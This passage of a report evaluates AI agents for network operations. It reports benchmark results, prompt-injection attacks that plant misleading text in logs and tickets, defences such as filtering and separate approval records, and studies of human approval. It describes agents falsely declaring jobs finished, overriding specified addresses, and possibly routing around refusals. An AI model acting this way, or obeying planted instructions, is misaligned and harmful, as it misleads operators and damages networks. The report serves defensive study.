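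The last row suggests that a company may not have to choose between a high fix score and a low regression score. GPT-5 mini achieved the highest fix score and kept the low regression score when it received all the information at the start and could spend its steps on editing and checking. But when Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, received everything at the start, its fix score fell from 20.0% to 14.8% and its regression score rose from 2.9% to 8.3%. The best set-up depends on the model, so a company that replaces the model has to test the whole system again.

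The agents also had an advantage that a company could not fully reproduce, because the verifier they consulted was the one that scored them, and it held a complete list of what the network was supposed to do. Few companies have such a list, and a verifier can't detect the loss of a connection that isn't on its list. Even with the complete list, some regressions remained, because the agent decided when to call the verifier and how to respond to the result. In this benchmark, a simple rule applied outside the model to reject every edit with a regression would have brought the regression score to zero.

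### Configuring equipment step by step

CORNETTO's agents edited files, and nothing ran until the verifier computed the result. In *NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), agents typed commands into emulated routers, which run a manufacturer's real router software on ordinary computers. They had 20 turns per job, in which they could read or change configurations, run diagnostic commands, wait, or declare the job finished. Hidden tests then checked whether the network behaved as the instructions required.

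Liu and colleagues wrote 96 tasks and made five versions of each, with different addresses, device names and other details, for 480 jobs in all. They tested two Qwen3 models and two DeepSeek-V4 models, with and without "thinking", a mode in which a model reasons at length before it answers.

| Model | Thinking | Average test score | Jobs passed in full | Ran out of turns | Wrong when declared finished |
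|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 33.7% | 4.6% | 83.3% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 45.7% | 9.4% | 44.6% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 65.6% | 23.3% | 47.3% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 72.8% | 42.1% | 20.8% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Off | 91.4% | 65.6% | 35.0% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | On | 93.3% | 79.4% | 24.6% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | Off | 96.1% | 85.2% | 23.5% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | On | 86.2% | 73.8% | 13.1% | 12% |

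The last column follows from the published rates. It leaves out runs in which the agent gave up without trying to change anything.

The average test score gives credit for partly finished jobs, so for every model it is higher than the share of jobs passed in full. Qwen3-32B without thinking passed about two thirds of the tests on average but finished fewer than a quarter of the jobs. On a live network, a half-finished change can be worse than none, for example if the agent removes an old route but doesn't add the new one.

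Liu and colleagues read failed runs and found four patterns. Some agents lacked the technical knowledge and used a method that belongs to a different routing protocol. Some kept running diagnostic commands until they ran out of turns. Others gave up after an unexpected error message, and one of those declared the job finished on its second turn without changing anything. The remaining agents changed details that the instructions had specified, including one that replaced the required addresses with its own addressing plan.

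When an agent gives up early, the network stays as it was, and a person can notice that the job isn't done. The invented addresses are more dangerous if the system can act. Liu and colleagues describe that configuration as reasonable in itself, so a quick inspection might have found nothing wrong. On a company network, every other device and firewall rule that relied on the original addresses would no longer have matched.

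Turning on thinking helped the three weaker models but lowered DeepSeek-V4-pro's pass rate by 11 percentage points. With thinking on, the model sometimes issued several actions in one turn, which the test did not allow, and then declared the job finished instead of correcting the format. This failure has little to do with its knowledge of networks, and a better-designed interface might prevent it. But a system allowed to change a real network would fail the same way if its software had this weakness.

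### Finding faults and repairing live systems

An agent has to diagnose a network problem before it can repair it. *A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) presents a test called NIKA, which scores agents on diagnosis but not repair. It covers 54 kinds of problem, including failed links, wrong settings, overloaded equipment and attacks.

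| Model | Noticed a problem | Found where it was | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.0% | 68.7% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.0% | 36.0% | 22.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 19.0% | 5.5% | 5.5% |

GPT-5 detected nearly nine problems in ten but identified the cause of only about half. Being told that something is wrong near a particular switch saves an engineer time, but a system that attempts a repair with only that information will often change the wrong thing. On larger networks, the agents detected problems about as often but had more trouble locating them and identifying their causes.

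Specialised systems can do much better at the tasks they are built for. Wang and colleagues cite BiAn, a system at Alibaba Cloud that found the faulty device in 95.5% of 357 incidents. BiAn assists human operators. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because its data are private.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on complete repairs of running systems. Its 90 problems come from cloud services rather than office networks, but include faults a company would recognise, such as wrong settings, failing disks and overloaded programs. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 repaired 40% to 79% of the problems, and in 27% to 61% of runs they repaired the problem and also explained it correctly.

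The agents did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Stratus, an agent designed for this work and running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed and repaired 64% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 18% of the new kinds. One new problem was a disk that sometimes failed to read data. Across nine runs in total, three different agents blamed the application reporting the errors and never suggested checking the disk.

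Clark and colleagues found that agents tended to treat the first anomaly they found as the cause. In one problem, a program was missing a required setting, but Stratus found a low memory limit on a different program and raised that instead. If Stratus had only suggested this change, an engineer would probably have rejected it after looking at the failing program, but a system that acts on its own makes the unnecessary change and leaves the fault in place.

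A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent understood the problem. Even when their first diagnosis was wrong, the agents repaired the system in 22% to 62% of runs, sometimes because they kept trying or because a standard remedy happened to work. Restarting a program, for example, can clear an alarm without removing its cause. If the agent then closes the case, the fault may return when nobody is looking for it.

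These tests cover only parts of the patching job described earlier. *PatchBench* (2026) evaluates agents at patching vulnerabilities by having them repair the program's code, which is the manufacturer's task in the running example. It also warns that language models may have memorised published security patches, which would make them look more capable than they are at repairing new flaws. A high score for writing patches is no evidence that an agent deploying a finished patch would find all 3,000 machines, respect the order-processing software's dependencies and notice a server that fails to restart.

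### What to measure instead of average success

An average success rate counts all failures equally. That's reasonable for a system that only gives advice, since most bad suggestions waste a few minutes of a reviewer's time. But a system that makes changes itself can fail by doing nothing or by cutting off a branch office, and a company needs to know how often each happens.

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) record whether the agent finished the job in each run and whether it damaged any existing service. They call a run a "dangerous success" if the agent sets up the new service but breaks an old one. Such a run would pass a test that checks only the new service. Their main measure of safety is the share of runs with no damage, and they argue that a network operator would need fewer than about one damaging run in 100,000.

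In one pilot, an unnamed model had to add, move and remove sites on a customer's running network. It completed none of six attempts when it typed raw commands, although it got about 85% of the connections right each time. It completed all six when it instead filled in a structured request that ordinary software carried out, checked and could undo. Scoring partial progress would have hidden most of this difference. Much of the improvement came from engineering outside the model, so a company should test the complete system it intends to use rather than rely on the model's reputation.

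None of the pilot's 88 runs damaged another customer's service, which is encouraging but proves little about rare accidents. If an agent causes no damage in $n$ independent runs, its true damage rate could plausibly be as high as $3/n$, which is 3.4% here. Showing that fewer than one run in 530 goes wrong, as the earlier example required, would take about 1,600 runs without a failure. Bracciale and colleagues attribute the lack of damage mostly to the network, which kept customers separate, so a mistake made for one could hardly affect another.

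Averages also hide the worst case. GPT-5 mini's regression score of 1.3% with the verifier could mean slight damage in many of the 231 scenarios, or no damage in 228 and new damage far worse than the original fault in the other three. A company could accept slight damage that is easy to repair, but might reject the system over three failures that severe. Test reports should therefore state how many runs caused any damage and describe the worst one.

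Repeated success matters because a company will use an agent many times. If an agent passes 85% of jobs and its failures are independent, it has only a 44% chance of passing five in a row. Failures that always occur in the same kind of job are easier to manage, because the company can forbid that class of change and allow the rest. In NetConfArena, however, 57% of the variation in scores for the median set-up was between versions of the same task, which differed only in details such as names and addresses. Part of that may be randomness in the models' answers. Either way, one successful firewall change is weak evidence that the next will succeed.

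An acting system also has to stop at the right point. DeepSeek-V4-pro without thinking was wrong in only 4% of the jobs it declared finished, so that declaration is fairly reliable. But it ran out of turns in 23.5% of jobs, and in about half of those the network already passed every test. On a live network, any further commands would have added risk with no benefit. Asadli and colleagues' agents also tended to use all their steps, and the test then submitted whatever edits existed. That is reasonable for scoring an experiment, but an acting system that runs out of time should undo its unfinished work and call a person.

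### Newer models

The scores describe models released in 2025 and the first half of 2026, and newer models have probably improved on many of them. A company still can't assume that a new model is safer because it solves more problems. GPT-5.2's fix score on CORNETTO was 12 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.1, but its regression score also rose, from 5.3% to 8.6%. A more capable model may attempt more edits, and some of the additional ones will be wrong.

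Scores from different benchmarks can't be combined into a trend. In *NetArena* (Zhou, Ruan and colleagues, 2025), agents averaged 13% to 38% on large, realistic requests, while DeepSeek-V4-pro scored 96% in NetConfArena a year later. Both the tasks and the models differ, so these two scores don't show how much agents have improved. Measuring improvement would require running the newest models on the same tasks and reporting regressions as well as repairs.

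### What emulated networks leave out

Researchers test agents on emulated and simulated networks because mistakes there harm nobody, but these networks are simpler than a company's own. NetConfArena's networks are small and don't combine equipment from different manufacturers. Its hidden tests check for unwanted side effects only where the instructions explicitly forbid them, so an agent could pass even if it opened a path that should be closed. CORNETTO's networks are larger, but its verifier checks each one only with all its links working, so an edit could pass and still remove the backup route a company needs when a cable fails.

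Timing and load are also hard to reproduce. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that emulation cannot show faults that occur only at high speed or on specialised hardware. Verifiers like CORNETTO's compute where traffic will go but not whether the links it uses will be too slow. An agent could therefore receive a perfect score after moving a company's backups onto the same link as its phone calls.

Emulated networks also have no users, so an agent isn't penalized for mistakes it corrects along the way. Liu and colleagues publish one successful run in which the agent had to make a certain network unreachable from one router. Its first attempt cut off a different router instead. The agent waited 30 seconds, checked the routes, found the error and reversed it, and the run passed every test. In a company, everyone behind the wrong router would have lost the connection in the meantime.

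## Can an attacker steer the system through the data it reads?

In the tests described so far, nobody was trying to deceive the agents. On a company network, some of the text an agent reads comes from outsiders, and an attacker can use that text to steer the agent towards a harmful change. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such attacks succeeded between 0% and more than 95% of the time, depending on the model and the defences around it. If the system only advises, the attacker must also get the false recommendation past a person, whereas a system that can act carries it out with an administrator's rights.

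### How data becomes an instruction

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which sentences the model should follow. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this weakness by placing text in the data that the model treats as an instruction or as trustworthy guidance.

An agent that maintains a network constantly reads text that an attacker may have written. Server logs record events such as failed logins, and often include whatever the visitor typed. Tickets contain whatever staff or customers write, devices carry free-text descriptions, and vendor notices arrive from outside. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes a system for investigating break-ins, recommends assuming that attackers write part of the logs. It lists earlier incident-response agents whose designers did not assume this.

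Suppose that, while the example company is patching its 3,000 machines, an attacker uses a ticket to falsely report that the download server has moved to a new address. A system that only advises drafts a firewall rule for that address, and the engineer may wonder why the address doesn't belong to the manufacturer, whereas a system that can act opens the firewall itself. The attacker needs no password because the system already has permission to make the change.

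Deception also undermines the earlier accuracy calculation, which treated errors as accidents. An attacker looks for inputs that cause errors and can use them repeatedly. In the original example, an acting system was allowed about one error in 530 changes. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, an attack on one job in 480 would use up that allowance, even if the system made no other mistakes. The attacker will also choose errors that do more damage than accidental ones. A system that gets 99.9% of ordinary jobs right may therefore still be unfit to act on data that outsiders can write.

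### Manipulated monitoring data

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) published the first security analysis of AI agents in IT operations, *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*. They set up three demonstration services (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), each with an agent that read monitoring data, diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. The simulated attacker could use only the public side of each service and knew nothing about the agent. An automated tool sent faulty requests that left misleading text in the error records.

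Each attack tried to make the agent propose one of three harmful repairs: adding an untrustworthy software source, downgrading to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The researchers tested every combination of the three repairs, the three services, two agent designs and two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) five times, for 180 trials in total. The agent proposed the attacker's repair in 90% of them. Another model scored the trials, and the researchers found no scoring mistakes in the 20 they checked by hand.

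GPT-4.1 with the more elaborate agent design resisted the attack best, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time. In a further test, where that agent inspected the services on a schedule instead of responding to an alarm, the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

Cruder attacks, which openly told the model to abandon its instructions, never worked, and the agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of those runs. The successful text looked like an explanation of the fault, so an agent could follow it while appearing to do its job. This also explains why detection tools did badly. Two of the three that Pasquini and colleagues tried missed every attack, and the third missed 85%.

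The 90% figure applies to models that are now old and to agents with no defence designed for this attack. It counts proposals, so it applies to systems that advise as well as those that act. The experiment didn't test how many proposals an engineer would have accepted.

### Would an approver notice?

A persuasive false recommendation can also get past an approver. Pasquini and colleagues noticed that agents often filled out the false diagnosis with true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact software version on the server. An engineer who checks the version will find it correct and may trust the rest.

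The approver may also depend on a summary that the attack has already distorted. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o mini in a purely advisory role, where it read security logs and could change nothing. Text imitating the log's own structure led it to omit or play down a real attack in 96% of summaries. False claims of authority made it label 68% of malicious records harmless. They tested only one small model and no human readers, but an engineer who sees only such a summary has little reason to open the log. Approval protects better when the approver can check the facts in a source that the attacker cannot write to.

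Even an imperfect approver helps. If the approver caught 80% of false repairs, as in the earlier illustration, 18% of attacks would get through instead of 90%. Ten independent attempts would still give the attacker an 86% chance of at least one success, but by then the approver would probably have rejected several strange proposals and might have warned colleagues. If the system acts without approval, nobody has a chance to notice the attempts unless other software raises an alarm.

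### Later tests on operations agents

Newer models differ widely in how well they resist planted text. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, gave eight models cloud logs and error reports containing 32 planted texts, five times each, and intercepted the commands before they ran. Told that they could investigate and fix problems, the models issued the planted command at these rates:

| Model | Issued the planted command |
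|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% |

When Shah told the models to report their findings rather than carry out repairs, the rate at which they issued the planted command fell below 2% for seven of the eight, but Llama still issued it in 30% of trials. The models had the same tools in both conditions, so a company that wants an advisory system should withhold those tools rather than rely on an instruction. Shah counted only commands, so a false repair could still have appeared in a report.

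The planted text still affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, despite its 0% result. The model issued other commands that Shah classed as dangerous in 19% of the trials, but in none of 50 trials with harmless logs. It had recognised the attack in 72% of trials, so noticing an attack didn't guarantee a safe response. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless logs, so an agent that obeys any command it finds in a record can do damage without an attacker.

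### Tampered patches and false reports

An attacker can also corrupt the patch itself. The usual defence is a digital signature, a code that the manufacturer computes from the file with a secret key. The company's machines check the signature before installation, and the check fails if anyone has altered the file since the manufacturer signed it. Ordinary software does this check, so no text can make it accept a bad signature.

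A signature cannot reveal tampering that happened before signing. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' network management product, Orion, before the company signed them. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the code went unnoticed for months. An approver or a 30-day wait probably would not have caught it.

Signatures also do little against the harmful repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment. An old version with known flaws still has a valid signature. A rule against installing older versions would stop that attack, but it would also block legitimate rollbacks after a bad patch. If the agent can add a software source to the trusted list, the machines will accept files that the attacker has signed.

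Even without a malicious file, a false vulnerability report could lead a system to shut down a harmless service or remove working software. Manufacturers can sign their notices and publish them in a fixed format that software can check, but a signature only shows who issued a notice and doesn't prove that it is true. Early warnings often come from independent researchers, so a company that accepts only manufacturers' notices will learn of some real flaws late.

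Making a report look urgent is especially useful to an attacker because a company may reasonably drop approval for patches that cannot wait. It should do so only when the claim of urgency comes from a source it has authenticated, and preferably from two.

### A compromised model service

Most companies reach a model over the internet, sometimes through an intermediary that passes requests to several providers. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) examines intermediaries that alter the model's answer on its way back. The model may then recommend the right change while the company's agent receives a different one, a problem that improving the model cannot prevent.

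*Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Palin, 2026), a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, recommends an encrypted connection that verifies the identity of the AI service. This stops an outsider from changing the service's answers in transit, but it doesn't stop a dishonest intermediary or an attacker inside the service. As a fallback, the draft recommends that software outside the model check every proposed change, whoever sent it. A compromised service could still propose the most harmful change the checks allow.

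Familiar suppliers can also send instructions that a customer's agent should not follow, so a company that trusts a supplier's software can still refuse to let the supplier's text direct an agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that, as an anti-abuse measure, the company had been sending AI agents prompts to obtain local data and operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud says it will stop. Shah cites a more destructive case in which an attacker hid an instruction to delete cloud resources in an extension for Amazon's programming assistant.

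### Replacing free text with structured data

One defence removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that learns which parts of each monitoring record an outsider can influence and replaces them with neutral labels. A username containing a false diagnosis becomes something like "user 12". The agent can still see that the same user failed to log in 40 times, but not what the user wrote.

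With the filter in place, none of the original attacks worked. The filter also had little effect on ordinary use, because diagnosing a fault rarely requires visitors' text. An agent completed 17 of 36 runs on common faults with the filter and 18 without it.

The filter protects only the fields that its designers have found, and a software update may add new ones. Some records also have no regular structure for it to recognise. Tickets and vendor notices are even harder to filter, because the system reads them for their free text. Pure numbers, such as a count of failed requests, cannot contain instructions, but an attacker can still mislead the system by sending more requests that fail.

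Companies can also restrict the model's output. Smith and Palin's design accepts only structured proposals and refers anything unreadable to a person. This prevents a model from inventing a new kind of command, but a well-formed proposal can still be wrong. When Pandey and Bhujang limited GPT-4o mini to prewritten answers, text imitating the log's structure still distorted 38% of its summaries. When the model assigned labels, false claims of authority succeeded 33% of the time with restricted answers and 15% of the time when the researchers only marked the log fields as untrusted.

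### Separating reading from permission

A company can also split the system into two parts. One reads untrusted text and proposes a change. The other holds the passwords, never receives that text, and checks the proposal against records that the first part cannot edit. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested this design on network operations, using 80 attack scenarios and three small models. The planted texts included blunt commands, fake approvals and false emergencies.

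| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Legitimate approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Warnings in the model's instructions | 25.6% | 100% |
| Marking the untrusted text | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Second call to the same model as a judge | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Checking a separate approval record | 0% | 100% |

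Blocking configuration changes still left 5% unsafe actions because some attacks were meant to obtain a confidential map of the network instead. The judge's average combined very different results across models, from 0% unsafe actions with Llama 3.1 8B to 29% with Qwen2.5 7B.

The approval check compared the device, the patch, the time and the request number with the company's own records. It scored perfectly because a fake approval in a ticket cannot change those records, and Shayoni and colleagues assumed that the attacker couldn't change them either. An attacker who can edit the records, or persuade an engineer to approve a bad change, will pass the check.

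The test also kept a person in the process, because each record approved one change. A system that acts without such approval needs standing limits on what it may do, and an attacker can try to cause harm within those limits. The scenarios also covered only a single decision. In a longer job, planted text could distort the diagnosis early and lead to a harmful change several steps later. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that records diagnosis in four stages, so that engineers can find the stage that went wrong and repeat the work from there.

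A check on proposed changes also cannot detect that a needed change is missing. If false data shows that a server already has the patch, the system won't propose installing it, and the server stays open to attack. As with the twelve forgotten laptops, only an independent inventory would reveal the problem, and here the attacker must have no way to influence that inventory.

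## Does human approval catch the errors?

In recent experiments, people caught between about 14% and 60% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI system's work, less than the 80% assumed in the earlier cost example. An advisory system therefore isn't safe merely because a person makes the final decision. That person needs enough information and time to judge a change, and a real ability to refuse it. No published experiment seems to have measured how many bad configuration changes network engineers catch, so most of the evidence comes from security analysts, programmers and people in other fields.

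### How often people accept wrong advice

People who work with automated systems often rely too much on the output and discount evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. Rejecting a change in an approval queue usually takes extra work too, because it requires an explanation, while approving takes one click.

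The best evidence from security staff is a Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), in which 167 professional analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and a control group worked without them. Bono reversed some verdicts to see whether analysts would notice. When the agent wrongly cleared a harmful email, 46% of the analysts with AI advice missed it, compared with 17% of the control group. When the agent wrongly flagged a harmless email, the advice made no significant difference.

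The advice also reduced false alarms. Analysts who saw correct "harmless" verdicts raised them on 14% of those emails, compared with 35% for the control group. But a missed attack usually does far more harm than a false alarm. The equivalent on a network is a false report that a server already has its patch, or that a firewall rule needs no attention. Security practitioners seem to know the danger of overreliance. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), they ranked it above the risk that a model invents facts.

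Three experiments in 2026 tested people who supervise AI agents:

- Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers an agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't detect.
- Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of the company's coding agent, which asks permission before it runs commands. For each of 1,053 paid testers, one request displayed a clearly dangerous command.
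- Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for.

| Experiment | Who judged | Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | People approving every action | Action outside the task | 60% |
| Bono | Security analysts with AI advice | Harmful email marked harmless | 54% |
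| Bono | Security analysts with AI advice | Harmless email marked harmful | 46% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Programmers | Defect that passed the tests | 39% |
| Anthropic | Paid software testers | Dangerous command | 14% |

Anthropic's figure is the lowest, although its planted error was the most obvious. Its testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing at stake, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. If real approvers did as badly, they would fall just short of the 15% needed to make an approver worth consulting in the earlier cost example.

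Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests that people object more readily when they can see what a whole job is meant to achieve.

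Approvers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they had missed a defect. The time they spent was a better guide. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Experience with Python helped, unlike experience with AI agents.

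Evidence from other fields suggests that experts doing their own work resist bad advice better than volunteers do. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine experiments but not in four others, all of which involved specialists on familiar tasks. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a sample from the US military academy at West Point had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice than the general public, after adjustment for other differences.

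Expertise doesn't fully protect against wrong advice, though. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) covers 560 assessments of tissue samples, in which medical experts gave their own estimate before seeing an AI system's. The experts abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times and corrected a wrong one after right advice 29 times. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

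### Enough information to judge

An approver can't judge a change from a request that leaves out its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents damaging users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not what the command would do. For example, a request to run an installation script looks routine, but approving it lets everything in the script run.

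A firewall rule has the same problem. The engineer in the patching example may see one line that looks correct and not realize that it opens a path to all 3,000 machines. To notice this, the engineer needs to know the configuration language, which machines are behind the firewall, and what other rules already permit.

Programmers report similar difficulties with AI-written code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible, and 55% had trouble reviewing large changes. Of the developers who carefully checked most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look.

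### Enough time to judge

Suppose an AI system sends an engineer 300 approval requests a day, and each takes two minutes to check. Working eight hours without breaks or other tasks, the engineer could check 240, leaving 60 more unread each day. Checking all 300 in that time would leave 96 seconds for each. If each request took 10.8 minutes, as it did for the successful programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, the company would need almost seven full-time reviewers. The 10.8 minutes include some programming, but two minutes is still optimistic for a firewall rule.

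People also pay less attention to each request when the queue is long. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that with approval fatigue, "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving". In its experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after more than 50 requests. At two minutes per request, the engineer with 300 requests would pass 50 in under two hours.

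The more accurate the system is, the harder it is for the engineer to stay attentive. If 3% of the 300 daily requests are wrong, the engineer can expect nine bad ones a day. If only 0.1% are wrong, the engineer has to notice one bad request about every three days, after approving roughly a thousand good ones.

Many users turn off approval requests altogether. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites earlier Anthropic figures in which full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions to over 40% as users gained experience. Automatic approval also contributed to 80 of the 290 file-damage reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping reviews under time pressure. People may therefore approve requests frequently because they are busy, so a company shouldn't treat frequent approval as evidence that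 they trust the system.

Knowing the risks doesn't solve the problem either. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems were also less careful about most types of action. These results are self-reported, but they give a company little reason to expect that training or a warning will be enough.

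### A real ability to refuse

Some products don't let users refuse an agent's actions. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one browser-based mode, users could neither approve nor deny actions. Another agent sometimes let an AI reviewer approve actions without telling the user, even though the user had chosen "Needs approval". A company should therefore test whether a refusal stops a change rather than rely on the name of the setting.

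An agent may also look for another way to do what the engineer has just refused. If the engineer rejects the firewall rule, for example, the agent might fetch the patch through a different server that the firewall already allows. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* encountered agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. A refusal should bar the agent from pursuing the same goal by any means until a person reopens the request.

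Pressure at work can make it impossible in practice for engineers to use their right to refuse. An engineer who delays an urgent patch may have to explain the delay to managers, while nobody questions an approval that turns out well. Engineers are more likely to refuse if they can ask for more information or pass a request to a specialist without being blamed for the delay.

### When the approver has to take over

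Approving good plans for months may leave engineers less prepared to repair a network themselves. A 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments, mostly with students, on tasks such as controlling simulated aircraft or industrial processes. More automation generally improved people's performance when the automation worked, with a rank correlation of 0.51 on a scale from −1 to 1. When the automation broke down and people had to do the job by hand, more automation was generally associated with worse performance, with a correlation of −0.34.

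The loss was greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. Among the experiments that made this change, of which there were at most six, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An advisory system that recommends a complete patching plan is already choosing the action, even though a person still approves the plan. Engineers might keep more of their skill if they chose between several options or carried out some changes themselves.

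Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which is a fair objection to applying the numbers to a network team. The experiments also measured how well people took over a task, not how well they caught a bad recommendation. The results give a company reason to rehearse manual repairs, but they don't show how often to do it.

### What people catch that systems miss

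The strongest case for keeping human approvers comes from a university's security operations centre, where Banstola, Irving and colleagues spent 14 months and built an AI agent that investigated alerts and drafted reports (*It is Not Yet Another Tool*, 2026). The agent could read data but not change anything. Experienced analysts used it on 108 alerts and reused its text in 91% of their reports, but they deleted its recommended action from 34 reports (31%).

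They often did so because they had information the agent lacked. In 15 cases, the agent was unsure about a kind of hidden connection that looks suspicious in isolation. The analysts knew that students at the university often set up such connections for ordinary reasons, so they closed the alerts as harmless. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also credits human oversight with supplying context, preferences and expertise, and with adapting to unexpected events. On the example network, an engineer may know that payroll runs tonight even though no inventory records it.

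Banstola and colleagues had no independent check on whether the analysts or the agent was right, so some of the deleted recommendations may have been good. When analysts changed a recommendation, they always reduced what it called for, and they never added an action that the agent had failed to propose. In Bono's trial, AI advice made analysts much more likely to miss a harmful email that the agent had cleared, but not significantly more likely to accept a false alarm. Approval may therefore be weak protection when a system fails to propose a change that it should have.

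People can also do better with an AI system's help than alone. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes another Microsoft trial, in which some of 162 identity administrators received an agent's suggestions about rules for who may sign in to company systems. The suggestions improved accuracy by 48% and cut the time needed to reach a given accuracy by 43%. The trial supports giving administrators advice, but it didn't measure overreliance or compare the administrators with the agent acting alone.

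Accountability is another reason to have a person decide. An AI system can't answer to customers or accept a risk on the company's behalf, and an analyst who signs a report has a personal reason to check it. But an engineer with 96 seconds per request can accept the blame for a change without having much influence over it. People can have more influence earlier in the process. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers begin overseeing agents during configuration and planning, well before they approve any action.

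### Designing requests that people can judge

An approval screen should show the exact difference between the old and new configurations, the systems affected, and whether the company can undo the change. For the firewall rule, the screen might contain the following.

| Item | What the engineer sees |
|---|---|
| Difference | One added line, beside the existing rules |
| Affected systems | 3,000 machines, including the order-processing servers |
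| Effect | These machines can reach one outside download server |
| Verifier's result | No other listed connection changes; backup links not checked |
| Undo | Removing the line restores the old rules |

Some evidence supports showing the difference. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected differences were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings. They may already have been more careful, so the survey doesn't prove that seeing the differences made them so.

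Showing analysts the original evidence seems to help as well. Analysts in Banstola and colleagues' study used the agent on only three alerts in its first four weeks. They began using it much more once it attached screenshots from the security tools it had consulted. The screenshots, which the language model couldn't have invented, let them confirm a finding without repeating the search. The increased use shows that analysts found the evidence useful, but not that they caught more errors.

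A verifier's result can help or mislead reviewers. Programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment easily noticed defects that made the tests fail but missed most of the defects that the tests didn't catch, even though the instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. A screen that shows "passed" may therefore discourage further checking, so it should also list what the verifier did not examine, such as the backup links in the example.

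### Asking less often

A company can also require approval only for risky classes of change. An engineer who has four hours a day for reviews and spends ten minutes on each can review 24 requests. If 300 arrive each day, the company would have to permit or forbid the other 276 in advance, or combine them into larger plans.

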